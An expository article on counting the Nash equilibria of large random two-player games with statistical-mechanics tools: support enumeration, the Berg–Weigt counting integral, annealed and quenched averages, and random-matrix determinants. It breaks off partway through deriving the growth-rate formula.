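# Counting Nash equilibria in large random two-player games with statistical mechanics

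## What is being counted, and in which random games?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that nobody gains by switching alone. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one, if players may randomise. Many games have several, and a two-player game with many strategies can have an enormous number. Since the late 1990s, physicists and economists have worked out how many to expect when the payoffs are random numbers. Most of their methods come from the statistical mechanics of disordered materials such as spin glasses, in which the strength and sign of the interaction between atoms vary randomly from pair to pair.

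### Games, strategies and equilibria

A bimatrix game has two players, X and Y. X picks one of N rows and Y simultaneously picks one of N columns. If they pick row i and column j, X receives aᵢⱼ and Y receives bᵢⱼ, so the N × N matrices a and b define the game. Each row or column is a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies: X plays row i with probability xᵢ, and Y plays column j with probability yⱼ. The support of a mixed strategy is the set of pure strategies that have positive probability, and we write k for its size. X's expected payoff is the sum of xᵢ aᵢⱼ yⱼ over all i and j, and Y's is the same sum with b in place of a.

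In a Nash equilibrium x is a best reply to y and y is a best reply to x. Taken literally, this means comparing x with infinitely many other mixed strategies. A short argument, which von Stengel (2021), in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, sets out under the name of the best response condition, cuts the job down to a finite check. Write rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ yⱼ for the payoff of row i against y, and u for the largest of these numbers. X's expected payoff is an average of the rᵢ with weights xᵢ, so it equals u − Σᵢ xᵢ(u − rᵢ). No term in that sum is negative. X therefore never gets more than u, and gets u only if every row in the support of x pays exactly u. With v for the corresponding payoff to Y, a pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium precisely when

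Σⱼ aᵢⱼ yⱼ ≤ u,  xᵢ ≥ 0,  xᵢ (Σⱼ aᵢⱼ yⱼ − u) = 0  for every row i,

Σᵢ xᵢ bᵢⱼ ≤ v,  yⱼ ≥ 0,  yⱼ (Σᵢ xᵢ bᵢⱼ − v) = 0  for every column j.

The inequalities on the left rule out profitable deviations. The complementarity conditions on the right require at least one of the two factors in each product to be zero, so each pure strategy is either unused or a best reply.

The smallest interesting case is the game in which both matrices are the 2 × 2 identity matrix. Both players win 1 if they choose the same action and nothing if they don't.

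| | Y plays column 1 | Y plays column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X plays row 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| X plays row 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Y plays column 1 with probability y. Row 1 then gives X an expected payoff of y, and row 2 gives 1 − y. If y is above ½, row 1 is X's only best reply, and column 1 is Y's only best reply to row 1, so in equilibrium both play their first strategy and get 1 each. If y is below ½, the same reasoning shows that both play their second strategy and again get 1 each. If y is exactly ½, both rows are equally good for X. Y is using both columns, so both must be best replies, which requires X to play each row with probability ½. The players then match half the time and get ½ each on average. The game therefore has exactly three equilibria.

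The N × N version behaves in the same way. For any non-empty set of k strategies, there is an equilibrium in which both players spread their probability evenly over the set and each gets a payoff of 1/k. The game therefore has 2ᴺ − 1 equilibria, as Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel (2026) recall in *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games*. With ten strategies per player, it has 1,023.

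### Why the number is finite, and why a large one is awkward

Some games have infinitely many equilibria. For example, if all payoffs are equal, every pair of strategies is an equilibrium. Such cases depend on coincidences among the payoffs, and the standard way to exclude them is to require the game to be nondegenerate, meaning that no mixed strategy with support size k has more than k pure best replies. A player who mixes k strategies has k − 1 free probabilities, enough to equalize the payoffs of k of the opponent's strategies. For another strategy to tie with these, the payoffs would have to satisfy an extra equation, which has probability zero when they are drawn from a continuous distribution.

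In a nondegenerate game, the two players' equilibrium strategies have supports of the same size. X's support lies inside the set of best replies to y, and that set is no larger than Y's support. By the same argument, Y's support is no larger than X's.

It also follows that the number of equilibria is finite. For any choice of k rows and k columns, requiring the chosen rows to have the same payoff u and Y's probabilities to sum to one gives k + 1 linear equations in k + 1 unknowns, which determine y and u. A matching set of equations determines x and v. Each pair of supports therefore yields at most one candidate, which is an equilibrium if all its probabilities are positive and no unused strategy has a higher payoff. The number of equal-sized pairs is the binomial coefficient C(2N, N) minus one. For N = 2 there are five pairs, and in the identity game three of them give equilibria, while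 the two mismatched pure pairs do not. For N = 18 there are more than nine billion pairs.

When a game has many Nash equilibria, it is hard to use game theory to predict how people will play. *Entropy and typical properties of Nash equilibria in two-player games* (Berg and Weigt, 1999) starts from this problem. The equilibria differ in their characteristics, and the theory gives no way to tell which one the players will choose. The identity game shows the difficulty. Both players prefer either pure equilibrium to the mixed one, but nothing in the definition of a Nash equilibrium favours one pure equilibrium over the other, and if X aims for one while Y aims for the other, both get zero. When the two payoff matrices differ, the players may also disagree about which equilibrium is better.

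Counting does not remove this problem, but it can show how bad the problem is and whether the equilibria resemble one another. If nearly all of them give the same payoff and use the same fraction of strategies, then not knowing which one the players will reach matters less than it seems to. However, real players need not pick equilibria with equal probability, so they may often reach one of the exceptions even if there are few of them.

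### The random games

Any answer depends on the game, and games with hundreds of strategies are too varied to study one at a time. The alternative is to draw the payoffs at random and look for properties that almost every large game shares. Berg and Weigt draw each pair (aᵢⱼ, bᵢⱼ), independently of all the other pairs, from a two-variable Gaussian distribution with mean zero, variance 1/N and correlation κ:

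p(a, b) = N / (2π√(1 − κ²)) · exp[ −N(a² − 2κab + b²) / (2(1 − κ²)) ].

Equivalently, we can draw a and an independent number c from the same Gaussian and set b = κa + √(1 − κ²) c. At κ = −1 this gives b = −a, a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Cosson and Massoulié (2026), in *The value of random zero-sum games*, note that such a game has a single equilibrium with probability one. At κ = 0 the two players' payoffs are independent. At κ = 1 they are identical, as in the identity game, and the players' only difficulty is coordination. In between, negative κ means that an outcome good for X tends to be bad for Y, and positive κ means that many outcomes are good for both.

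The mean and variance of the payoffs can be chosen for convenience, because adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs, or multiplying them by a positive number, changes no best reply and hence no equilibrium. A variance of 1/N is convenient because the strategy weights are also rescaled to sum to N instead of 1. If a player spreads probability over a sizeable fraction of the strategies, each weight is then of order one. For a fixed y, the payoff Σⱼ aᵢⱼ yⱼ of row i is a Gaussian number with variance (1/N) Σⱼ yⱼ². This mean squared weight is the self-overlap q, which is also of order one, so payoffs stay finite as N grows. The payoff level ν is the payoff that every used row earns in these units. Dividing ν by √N gives the payoff in a game whose entries have variance one and whose probabilities sum to one. These conventions suit heavily mixed equilibria but not pure ones, where a single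 weight of N makes payoffs grow without limit as N increases.

*Statistical mechanics of random two-player games* (Berg, 2000) states that for large N only the first two moments of the payoff distribution (means, variances and the correlation κ) matter, so the choice of a Gaussian hardly affects the results. The same is generally true of disordered systems in which every component interacts with every other. The intuition comes from the central limit theorem, since a row's payoff is a sum of many small terms and is therefore nearly Gaussian whatever the distribution of the individual terms. *Matrix Games, Mixed Strategies, and Statistical Mechanics* (Berg and Engel, 1998) checked this for zero-sum games by letting each payoff be either +1/√N or −1/√N, and obtained results virtually identical to those for Gaussian payoffs.

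This is a good argument but not a proof. The central limit theorem applies directly when the weights are fixed in advance, but equilibrium weights depend on the payoffs they multiply. The theorem also requires a finite variance, which the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution lacks. *Nash equilibria of Cauchy-random zero-sum and coordination matrix games* (Roberts, 2006) uses that distribution to test how much the choice of payoff distribution matters.

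The independence of different entries is a stronger assumption than the Gaussian shape. In a real game, similar strategies, such as two neighbouring prices or two slightly different auction bids, should have similar consequences, and Berg and Engel remark that such correlations would arise quite naturally. The games in the ensemble lack these correlations and have no structure beyond κ, so results about them carry over to structured games only with further argument.

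### Growth rates and two kinds of average

The number of equilibria, written 𝒩, typically grows exponentially with N in these games, except at κ = −1. The natural way to describe such a number is by its growth rate. Berg defines the entropy of equilibria as

S = (1/N) ln 𝒩,

so that 𝒩 = exp(NS). One extra strategy for each player multiplies the number of equilibria by roughly exp(S). In the identity game S tends to ln 2 ≈ 0.693, since the count doubles each time. The measure is deliberately coarse: a factor of N³ in 𝒩 adds only 3 ln N / N to S, which vanishes for large N. But small differences in S are enormous differences in number. At N = 100 a growth rate of 0.1 means about 22,000 equilibria, and a rate of 0.2 means about 485 million.

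The same arithmetic explains how nearly all equilibria of a large game can look alike. The number of equilibria at each payoff level ν grows exponentially with N, at a rate S(ν). Equilibria at the level with the highest rate far outnumber the rest. At N = 200, a level whose rate is only 0.05 lower has about 22,000 times fewer equilibria. An equilibrium drawn uniformly from all of them will therefore almost surely come from the level with the highest rate, and physicists call such an equilibrium typical.

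S still depends on which game is drawn. Similarly, the energy of a disordered material depends on the strengths of its interactions, which nobody knows in full for a particular sample. Physicists don't need to know them all, because two large samples made in the same way have almost the same energy per atom. They call such a quantity self-averaging. Its average over the disorder, here the random payoffs, is also its value in almost any single large sample. Berg assumes that S is self-averaging because NS should grow in proportion to the size of the game, as an energy does.

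The number 𝒩 itself is usually not self-averaging, so it matters which of two averages is used. The quenched average is the mean of log 𝒩 over games, and the annealed average is the logarithm of the mean of 𝒩. As a made-up example, suppose that almost every game with N = 100 has e¹⁰ equilibria, about 22,000, but one game in e²⁰, about one in 485 million, has e⁴⁰. The rare games add e²⁰ to the mean of 𝒩, raising it to about 485 million, which is far from the number of equilibria in either kind of game. The annealed growth rate is therefore 0.2, while the quenched rate is 0.1, which is correct for almost every game.

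*High-dimensional random landscapes* (Ros, 2025) gives the general version. If a growth rate y occurs with probability exp(−N f(y)), the typical rate is the y at which f(y) is zero, while the mean count is dominated by the y that maximizes y − f(y). These values differ because raising y slightly above the typical rate increases the count by a larger factor than it reduces the probability. The growth rate of the mean, called the annealed rate, is never smaller than the typical rate because the logarithm is concave.

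The annealed average is useful because it is much easier to calculate. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the mean number of equilibria is the number of pairs of k-sized supports times the probability that a given pair has an equilibrium, summed over k. The mean of ln 𝒩 cannot be split up this way. Physicists calculate it with the replica method, which uses the identity ln 𝒩 = lim (𝒩ⁿ − 1)/n as n goes to zero. They average 𝒩ⁿ for whole numbers n, find a formula in n, and continue the formula down to n = 0, a step for which they have no general proof.

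How much the choice of average matters depends on the problem. Lacroix-A-Chez-Toine, Le Doussal and Ros (2026), in *Typical number and stability of equilibria in large non-reciprocal complex systems*, studied the rest points of many variables driven by random forces and found that the two rates agree only when the interactions are fully non-reciprocal. For bimatrix games, Berg and Weigt put the gap in S at no more than 3 per cent.

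### How the subject developed

Researchers studied random zero-sum games first, starting in the 1960s according to Cosson and Massoulié. Roberts reports that early attempts to find the distribution of support sizes and payoffs led to intractable integrals, so researchers turned to numerical work. Berg and Engel introduced the replica method in 1998. Each of their games had a single equilibrium, so they calculated its payoff and the fraction of strategies it used instead of counting equilibria.

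Berg and Weigt moved on to general bimatrix games in 1999, introduced κ, and computed the annealed growth rate, an upper bound on the typical rate. In 2000, Berg calculated the quenched rate with the replica method. Both papers compared their formulas with equilibria found by computer in small games.

The rigorous result came from economics. *The Expected Number of Nash Equilibria of a Normal Form Game* (McLennan, 2005) derived a formula for the mean number of equilibria with given supports, for any number of players. It drew each player's payoffs uniformly from a high-dimensional sphere, which for counting is equivalent to drawing independent Gaussians because the two differ only by a rescaling. *Asymptotic expected number of Nash equilibria of two-player normal form games* (McLennan and Berg, 2005) made the two-player case explicit and worked out its behaviour for large N. Roberts calls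 the theorem in that second paper definitive for independent payoffs. The theorem covers the mean number at κ = 0, but not the typical number or Gaussian games with any other correlation.

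## How can one game's equilibria be counted by an integral?

The direct way to count a game's equilibria is to try every pair of supports. Ickstadt and colleagues credit this method, support enumeration, to Dickhaut and Kaplan (1991). In a nondegenerate game, for each choice of k rows and k columns, it solves the linear equations that give the chosen strategies equal payoffs, then checks the solution. A candidate fails if an unused strategy has a higher payoff or if a probability is negative. Both happen in a 3 × 2 game that von Stengel works through, when rows 1 and 3 are paired with both columns. To make X indifferent between the two rows, Y must play each column half the time. Rows 1 and 3 then give X a payoff of 3, but the unused row 2 gives 3.5. To make Y indifferent between the columns, X would have to play row 1 with probability 3/2 and row 3 with probability −1/2.

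This procedure is enough for a single small game, but it is awkward to average over random games because it consists of many separate cases, each with its own equations and tests. Berg and Weigt replaced it with one integral in which the payoffs appear explicitly. For a given game, the integral is no easier to evaluate than the list of supports. Its only advantage is that we can average it.

From here on, the weights of each strategy sum to N instead of 1, and u and v are the payoffs of X and Y on that scale. In the 2 × 2 identity game, the two pure equilibria then have weights (2, 0) or (0, 2) and payoffs of 2. The mixed equilibrium has weights (1, 1) and payoffs of 1.

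### One number per strategy

By the complementarity conditions, each row i has either zero weight xᵢ or zero payoff difference Σⱼ aᵢⱼ yⱼ − u. The weight is never negative and the difference is never positive, so a single number can hold both:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ  if X plays row i,

x̃ᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ yⱼ − u  if X does not.

A positive x̃ᵢ is a weight, and a negative one is a payoff shortfall. The same definition with b and v gives ỹⱼ for Y's columns. We recover the weights by replacing negative values with zero, which we write as xᵢ = x̃ᵢΘ(x̃ᵢ), where the step function Θ(z) is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z.

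In these variables, all the equilibrium conditions except the total weight collapse into one equation per strategy:

Iˣᵢ = x̃ᵢ Θ(−x̃ᵢ) − (Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ỹⱼ Θ(ỹⱼ) − u) = 0  for every row i,

Iʸⱼ = ỹⱼ Θ(−ỹⱼ) − (Σᵢ x̃ᵢ Θ(x̃ᵢ) bᵢⱼ − v) = 0  for every column j.

Every solution meets the conditions on each row i, so no inequality has to be checked separately. If x̃ᵢ is positive, the first term vanishes and the equation sets row i's payoff to u. If x̃ᵢ is negative, the row has no weight and its payoff is u + x̃ᵢ, which is less than u. If x̃ᵢ were 0, row i would be unused but still a best reply, which cannot happen at an equilibrium of a nondegenerate game.

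The identity game has these solutions:

| Equilibrium | x̃ | ỹ | u and v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play their first strategy | (2, −2) | (2, −2) | 2 |
| Both play their second strategy | (−2, 2) | (−2, 2) | 2 |
| Both mix equally | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |

In the first line, row 2's payoff against column 1 is 0, which is 2 less than u, so x̃₂ = −2. The equations have no solution for a pair of supports that doesn't give an equilibrium. For example, suppose X plays only row 1 and Y plays only column 2. Row 1's payoff is 0, so Iˣ₁ = 0 requires u = 0. Row 2's payoff is 2, so Iˣ₂ = 0 requires x̃₂ = 2, but x̃₂ has to be negative if X doesn't play row 2.

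The signs of the x̃ᵢ and ỹⱼ determine the supports. There are 4ᴺ sign patterns, and within each pattern the equations are linear. An integral over all x̃ and ỹ therefore covers every pair of supports, and Berg describes it as support enumeration carried out analytically.

### Making each solution count once

The Dirac delta function δ(z) is an infinitely narrow spike at z = 0 with area 1. An integral over a delta function of some equation picks up a contribution wherever the equation holds and nothing elsewhere. The contribution need not be 1, though. The equation 3z − 6 = 0 has one solution, but the integral of δ(3z − 6) over z is 1/3, because the steeper the function, the faster it passes through the spike. Multiplying by the slope corrects this. For a function f of one variable, the number of solutions of f(z) = 0 is

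∫ dz |f′(z)| δ(f(z)).

With many equations in as many unknowns, the slope becomes the Jacobian determinant, the determinant of the matrix of all partial derivatives. Its absolute value is the factor by which the equations stretch a small volume around the solution. Berg and Weigt apply this to the 2N equations I = 0, with two more delta functions for the total weights:

𝒩(u, v) = ∫ dx̃ dỹ δ(Σᵢ x̃ᵢΘ(x̃ᵢ) − N) δ(Σⱼ ỹⱼΘ(ỹⱼ) − N) ∏ᵢ δ(Iˣᵢ) ∏ⱼ δ(Iʸⱼ) |det D|.

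D is the 2N × 2N matrix of derivatives of the Iˣᵢ and Iʸⱼ with respect to the x̃ᵢ and ỹⱼ. 𝒩(u, v) is a density, the number of equilibria per unit range of the two payoffs. Integrating it over u and v gives the total number of equilibria.

Most of D turns out to be irrelevant. At the equilibrium of the identity game where both players use their first strategy, it looks like this:

| | x̃₁ | x̃₂ | ỹ₁ | ỹ₂ |
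|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iˣ₁ | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Iˣ₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Iʸ₁ | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Iʸ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The columns for the unused strategies, x̃₂ and ỹ₂, contain a single 1 and otherwise zeros. This is true in any game, because a small change in the shortfall of an unused strategy affects nobody's payoff. We can delete each such column, together with the row that contains its 1, without changing the size of the determinant. Only the strategies in the supports are left, and they form a matrix with zeros in its two diagonal blocks and payoffs in the other two. If a′ and b′ are the parts of a and b with rows and columns in the supports, then

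|det D| = |det a′| · |det b′|.

If the two players' supports had different sizes, a′ and b′ would not be square and det D would be zero. This is consistent with the rule that both supports have the same size at any equilibrium of a nondegenerate game. In the identity game, a′ and b′ are identity matrices, so |det D| is 1 at all three equilibria.

Doubling all of X's payoffs shows why the integral includes the determinant. The equilibria stay the same, but at the mixed equilibrium X's two equations now contain 2ỹ₁ and 2ỹ₂ in place of ỹ₁ and ỹ₂, so integrating their delta functions at a given u yields a quarter as much as before. det a′ rises from 1 to 4, which exactly cancels this reduction.

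### The two weight constraints

The formula still has a small flaw, which shows up if we carry out the integral for the original identity game. For the pure equilibrium in the table, Iˣ₁ = 0 sets ỹ₁ = u. The constraint on Y's weights becomes δ(u − 2), whose integral over u is 1. X's weights give another 1, so this equilibrium is correctly counted once. At the mixed equilibrium, the equations set both ỹ₁ and ỹ₂ equal to u. The constraint becomes δ(2u − 2), whose integral is ½, and the integral over v gives another ½. The mixed equilibrium therefore counts as ¼, and the total is 2¼ instead of 3.

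In general, each equilibrium receives the weight |uv|/N² instead of 1 because D covers only 2N equations and 2N unknowns, whereas the full problem has 2N + 2 of each, counting the weight constraints and the payoffs u and v. Including the extra equations and unknowns in the Jacobian multiplies |det D| by N²/|uv| and restores a weight of 1. The correction does not affect growth rates, because it multiplies 𝒩 only by a factor of order N² when u and v are of order one.

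Von Stengel's method avoids the constraints altogether. It first adds a constant to each player's payoffs, if necessary, so that a best reply always earns a positive amount. It then rescales the strategies so that both equilibrium payoffs are 1, and leaves the total weights free. The unknowns are now just x̃ and ỹ, the 2N × 2N determinant is the correct one, and the integral counts every equilibrium exactly once. However, it also counts one spurious solution, which von Stengel calls the artificial equilibrium. In this solution all weights are zero, every strategy has payoff 0, and every shortfall is −1, so the equations I = 0 hold. In the identity game the integral is 4, which counts three real equilibria and the artificial one.

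### Why the absolute value matters

Berg calls the absolute value of the determinant the "most awkward term" in the formula. Determinants are sums of products and are fairly easy to average, but their absolute values are harder to average. The formula needs the absolute value because without it some equilibria would count as +1 and others as −1.

Von Stengel's normalisation makes the signs easy to read off. For supports of size k,

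det D = (−1)ᵏ det a′ det b′.

In the identity game, this sign is −1 at each pure equilibrium and +1 at the mixed one. At the artificial equilibrium, all strategies are unused, D is the identity matrix and the determinant is +1. The four signs sum to zero. By convention, the index of an equilibrium is the opposite of this sign, so the pure equilibria have index +1, the mixed one has index −1, and the indices of the three real equilibria sum to +1.

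That sum is the same in every nondegenerate game. Von Stengel proves this by pairing off the solutions, in a simpler version of Lloyd Shapley's 1974 proof. He picks one strategy, say row 1, and drops the requirement that it be either unused or a best reply. The points that satisfy all the other conditions form a set of paths (and possibly some closed loops), and each path ends where row 1 meets the dropped requirement too. The ends of the paths are exactly the equilibria, including the artificial one. He shows that the determinant has opposite signs at the two ends of any path, so the signs of all the solutions cancel in pairs. Removing the artificial equilibrium, whose index is −1, leaves a sum of +1.

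In the identity game, one path runs from the artificial equilibrium to the one where both players use their first strategy. Another runs from the mixed equilibrium to the one where both use their second strategy. Because the paths pair up all the equilibria, including the artificial one, the number of actual equilibria is always odd.

A signed count therefore cannot measure how many equilibria a game has. The 10 × 10 identity game has 512 equilibria with index +1, those with supports of odd size, and 511 with index −1. For the real equilibria, the integral gives 1,023 with the absolute value and 1 without it, the same as for a game with a single equilibrium. Without the absolute value, the growth rate would be zero for every nondegenerate game.

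Writing the equilibrium conditions as a different set of equations would not give more informative signs either. Wilson and Govindan (1997), in *Uniqueness of the index for Nash equilibria of two-player games*, proved that all maps whose zeros are the equilibria of a given two-player game give the same index, which agrees with Shapley's.

A similar cancellation occurs with ordinary curves. The peaks and troughs of a smooth curve are the points where its slope is zero, and the formula for counting them contains the absolute value of the second derivative. *High-Dimensional Random Fields and Random Matrix Theory* (2013) points out that without the absolute value, the formula gives the number of troughs minus the number of peaks. Since peaks and troughs alternate, this difference depends only on how the curve behaves at its two ends, not on how many peaks and troughs it has.

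### Where the method comes from

Berg and Weigt took the device from the theory of neural networks. Manfred Opper, Peter Kuhlmann and Andreas Mietzner had used it in *Convexity, internal representations and the statistical mechanics of neural networks* (1997) to count the patterns of internal activity a network can produce. In *On the Annealed VC Entropy for Margin Classifiers*, Opper spells out the steps for a perceptron, a simple classifier that separates two classes of points with a flat boundary. The task is to decide whether some boundary can separate the points with at least a given margin on each side.

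In the best such boundary, each data point either lies exactly at the margin and helps determine the boundary, or lies further away and has no influence. Likewise, in a game, a strategy is either a best reply with positive weight or an inferior one with none. Opper stores each point's influence and excess distance in one variable, writes all the conditions as a single set of equations, and puts these into delta functions multiplied by a determinant. The integral is simpler than in a game because the best boundary is unique, so the integral can only be 0 or 1. The determinant also needs no absolute value, because the determinant of a matrix of inner products is never negative.

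Averaging the integral over random payoffs gives a version of the Kac–Rice formula, which gives the mean number of solutions of a set of random equations. The formula is named after Mark Kac and Stephen Rice, but according to *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (2025), the name came into use only after Rice's work on the zeros of random Gaussian functions.

The standard formula assumes smooth functions, and *Kac-Rice formula* (2022), a survey of the mathematics, warns that it does not hold for random functions that are not differentiable. The equations I = 0 have kinks wherever some x̃ᵢ or ỹⱼ passes through zero, but we can still apply the formula separately within each sign pattern, where the equations are linear. If the game is nondegenerate, no solution lies on a kink.

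Ecologists face nearly the same counting problem. *Quenched complexity of equilibria for asymmetric Generalized Lotka-Volterra equations* (Ros, Roy and colleagues, 2023) counts the equilibria that no absent species can invade, in a model where many species affect one another's growth at random. In these equilibria, each species is either present with a growth rate of zero or absent with a negative growth rate. Abundance therefore plays the role of a strategy's weight, and growth rate plays the role of its payoff shortfall. The calculation uses the same delta functions and absolute determinant, but it sums explicitly over the possible sets of surviving species instead of merging abundance and growth rate into one variable. The determinant has one block instead of two because the model has only one interaction matrix.

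In that setting it also makes sense to drop the condition on absent species, and *Fragile vs robust Multiple Equilibria phases in generalized Lotka-Volterra model* (2026) distinguishes the number of uninvadable equilibria from the number of all equilibria. An ecosystem can stay at an invadable equilibrium as long as the invader never arrives. The corresponding points in a game are not equilibria, because the player can always switch to the better strategy.

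## How does averaging over games give a growth rate?

When we average the counting integral over random games, we integrate out the 2N² payoffs, so the mean number of equilibria depends on only a few bulk quantities.

Ros lists three properties that make this kind of count possible, and Berg and Weigt rely on all three: Gaussian randomness, isotropy (no preferred direction) and large dimension. Because the payoffs are Gaussian, they can be integrated out exactly, leaving an expression that depends on the strategies only through a few sums, such as their mean squared weight. For large N, random matrix theory gives the determinant, and a single value of each of these sums dominates the integral, which yields the annealed growth rate.

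### Integrating out the payoffs

The payoffs sit inside delta functions, where they are hard to average. We can move them into an exponent by writing each delta function as an integral over waves,

δ(z) = (1/2π) ∫ dẑ exp(−ı ẑ z),

where ı is the square root of −1, written without a dot to distinguish it from the row number i. This introduces one auxiliary variable x̂ᵢ for each row and one ŷⱼ for each column. With xᵢ and yⱼ for the actual weights, which are zero for unused strategies, the payoffs now appear only in the determinant and in the factor

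exp{ ı Σᵢⱼ (aᵢⱼ x̂ᵢ yⱼ + bᵢⱼ xᵢ ŷⱼ) }.

Different entries of the matrices are independent, so we can average this factor one entry at a time. For a Gaussian pair (a, b) with variance 1/N and correlation κ, and any numbers s and t,

mean of exp{ı(as + bt)} = exp{ −(s² + 2κst + t²) / (2N) }.

Setting s = x̂ᵢyⱼ and t = xᵢŷⱼ and multiplying over all entries gives

exp{ −½ qʸ Σᵢ x̂ᵢ² − ½ qˣ Σⱼ ŷⱼ² + N κ Rˣ Rʸ },

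with the abbreviations

qˣ = (1/N) Σᵢ xᵢ²,  Rˣ = (1/N) Σᵢ ı x̂ᵢ xᵢ,

and the same for Y. Here qˣ is the self-overlap of X's strategy. The meaning of Rˣ is less obvious. Adding a small bonus to the payoff of row i multiplies the integrand by exp(ı x̂ᵢ × bonus), so a factor of ı x̂ᵢ is what we get by differentiating with respect to that bonus. R therefore measures how a strategy's weight responds, on average over the equilibria being counted, to a small improvement in its payoff.

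The correlation κ appears only in the coefficient of RˣRʸ. At κ = 0 that term vanishes, and each player's payoffs depend on the other player's strategy only through its self-overlap.

### The determinant

The determinant also depends on the payoffs. At an equilibrium where each player uses k = pN strategies, |det D| = |det a′| · |det b′|, where a′ and b′ are the k × k blocks of payoffs between used strategies. A determinant is the product of the matrix's eigenvalues, so the logarithm of its absolute value is the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues' absolute values. For a large matrix, we only need the distribution of the eigenvalues to find that sum.

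The circular law describes this. As *A geometrical triumvirate of real random matrices* (2012) states it, take a k × k matrix of independent entries with variance 1 and divide its eigenvalues by √k. As k grows, they become uniformly distributed over the disc of radius 1 in the complex plane. The entries of a′ have variance 1/N instead of 1, so its eigenvalues fill a disc of radius √(k/N) = √p. The fraction of them at a distance between r and r + dr from the centre is 2r dr/p, and therefore

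ln |det a′| ≈ pN ∫₀^√p (2r/p) ln r dr = ½ N p (ln p − 1).

The block b′ contributes the same amount. Together they give

|det D| ≈ exp{ N p (ln p − 1) }.

The logarithms of the two determinants add, so the correlation between a and b does not affect the average of the sum, as Berg points out.

This is the average of a logarithm, whereas an annealed calculation uses the average of the determinant. Here the two grow at the same rate, though in general they may not. *Concentration of random determinants and permanent estimators* (2009) writes the determinant of a Gaussian matrix as a product of the distances from each row to the space spanned by the rows before it. If the entries have variance 1, the squares of these distances behave as independent chi-square variables with means 1, 2, …, k, so the mean squared determinant is k!. *Random matrices* (2011) shows that the logarithm of the determinant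 is approximately normal, with centre ½ ln (k − 1)! and a standard deviation of only √(½ ln k).

The mean size of the determinant lies between its typical size and its root mean square, √k!. By Stirling's approximation, both have a logarithm of about ½k(ln k − 1). Changing the variance from 1 to 1/N subtracts ½k ln N, which gives ½Np(ln p − 1) again. The same bounds apply to the product |det a′| · |det b′| at any κ. For example, at κ = 1 the two blocks are equal, so the mean of this product is exactly the mean squared determinant.

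The payoffs in a′ and b′ also have to satisfy the equilibrium conditions, so we should average the determinant only over payoffs that do. Berg and Weigt instead assumed that the determinant is self-averaging and effectively uncorrelated with the rest of the integrand, so they averaged it separately. They report checking this assumption by including the determinant in the full average.

Ros and colleagues explain why such an assumption should hold for their ecological model. The equilibrium equations fix only the product of the random matrix and the vector of abundances. If we rotate the axes so that this vector lies along the first one, the equations fix one column of the matrix and, if the interactions are correlated, also change the statistics of one row. Changing one row and one column of a large matrix can shift a few eigenvalues but does not affect their overall density.

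In a game, X's equilibrium conditions fix the product of a′ with y, and Y's conditions fix the product of x with b′. When κ is not zero, each set of conditions also gives some information about the other matrix. The conditions therefore disturb each block in one row and one column, and the argument still holds.

Ros and colleagues argue that unusual matrices don't dominate the mean by comparing exponents. The probability that the eigenvalue density of a k × k matrix differs noticeably from its limit falls like exp(−constant × k²), but a different density changes the determinant only by a factor of exp(constant × k). For large k, this change is too small to offset the low probability. The argument is not a rigorous proof, but for κ = 0 McLennan and Berg's exact formula for the mean confirms the resulting growth rate.

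At p = 0.316, the dominant value when κ = 0, the determinant multiplies the integrand by about exp(−0.68N). This is a large correction, because the growth rate itself is only 0.28.

### One integral for every strategy

After averaging, the rows interact with one another only through sums such as Σᵢ xᵢ². If these sums had known values, each row could be treated on its own. The standard trick is to turn them into variables. For example, we insert a delta function that sets q equal to (1/N) Σᵢ xᵢ², write that delta function as an integral over waves too, and integrate over q at the end. Each such variable brings a partner from its wave integral:

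| Order parameter | What it fixes | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| q | mean squared weight | q̂ |
| p | fraction of strategies used | p̂ |
| R | response of weight to payoff | the other player's R |
| none needed | total weight, already set to N | E |

R needs no new conjugate variable because the term NκRˣRʸ already contains one R for each player. To separate the players, we replace this term with −NκRˣRʸ + κRʸ Σᵢ ı x̂ᵢxᵢ + κRˣ Σⱼ ı ŷⱼyⱼ and integrate over Rˣ and Rʸ as independent variables. At the stationary point, Rˣ and Rʸ equal their original definitions, and the new expression equals the original term.

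The exponent is now a sum of separate terms, one for each row and one for each column. All rows have identical terms, so their integrals multiply to give Zᴺ, where Z is an integral for a single strategy. Berg and Weigt found that the largest number of equilibria occurs when both players receive the same payoff ν, and all the order parameters are then the same for both. Dropping the player labels, we have

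Z = ∫ dx̃ (dx̂/2π) exp{ −½q̂x² − Ex − p̂Θ(x̃) − ½q x̂² − ı x̂ [x̃Θ(−x̃) + ν − κRx] },

where x = x̃Θ(x̃) as before. The integral over x̂ is Gaussian. Splitting what is left into negative x̃ (an unused strategy) and positive x̃ (a used one) gives

Z = Φ(ν/√q) + e^(−p̂) ∫₀^∞ dx exp(−½q̂x² − Ex) · exp{ −(ν − κRx)²/(2q) } / √(2πq),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

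The first term describes an unused row, whose payoff is Gaussian with mean zero and variance q. This payoff must be less than ν, which has probability Φ(ν/√q). The second term describes a used row with weight x. Its payoff must be exactly ν, so the term contains a probability density instead of a probability. This density is centred on κRx, not on zero, because the other player has adjusted to the row being in use. The remaining factors, which contain q̂, E and p̂, enforce the required values of the mean squared weight, the total weight and the number of used strategies.

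### The formula for S_κ(ν)

The mean number of equilibria is now an integral of exp(N × something) over a fixed number of order parameters. As N grows, the saddle-point method becomes accurate. The integral is dominated by the point where the exponent is stationary, and everything else affects 𝒩 only by factors that do not change its growth rate. For each player, the exponent divided by N is

½qq̂ + E + pp̂ − ½κR² + ½p(ln p − 1) + ln Z.

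The fourth and fifth terms are one player's half of the coupling term and of the determinant. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives p̂ = −½ ln p. The terms containing p outside ln Z then reduce to −½p, and the factor e^(−p̂) in Z becomes √p. After integrating over x, we get

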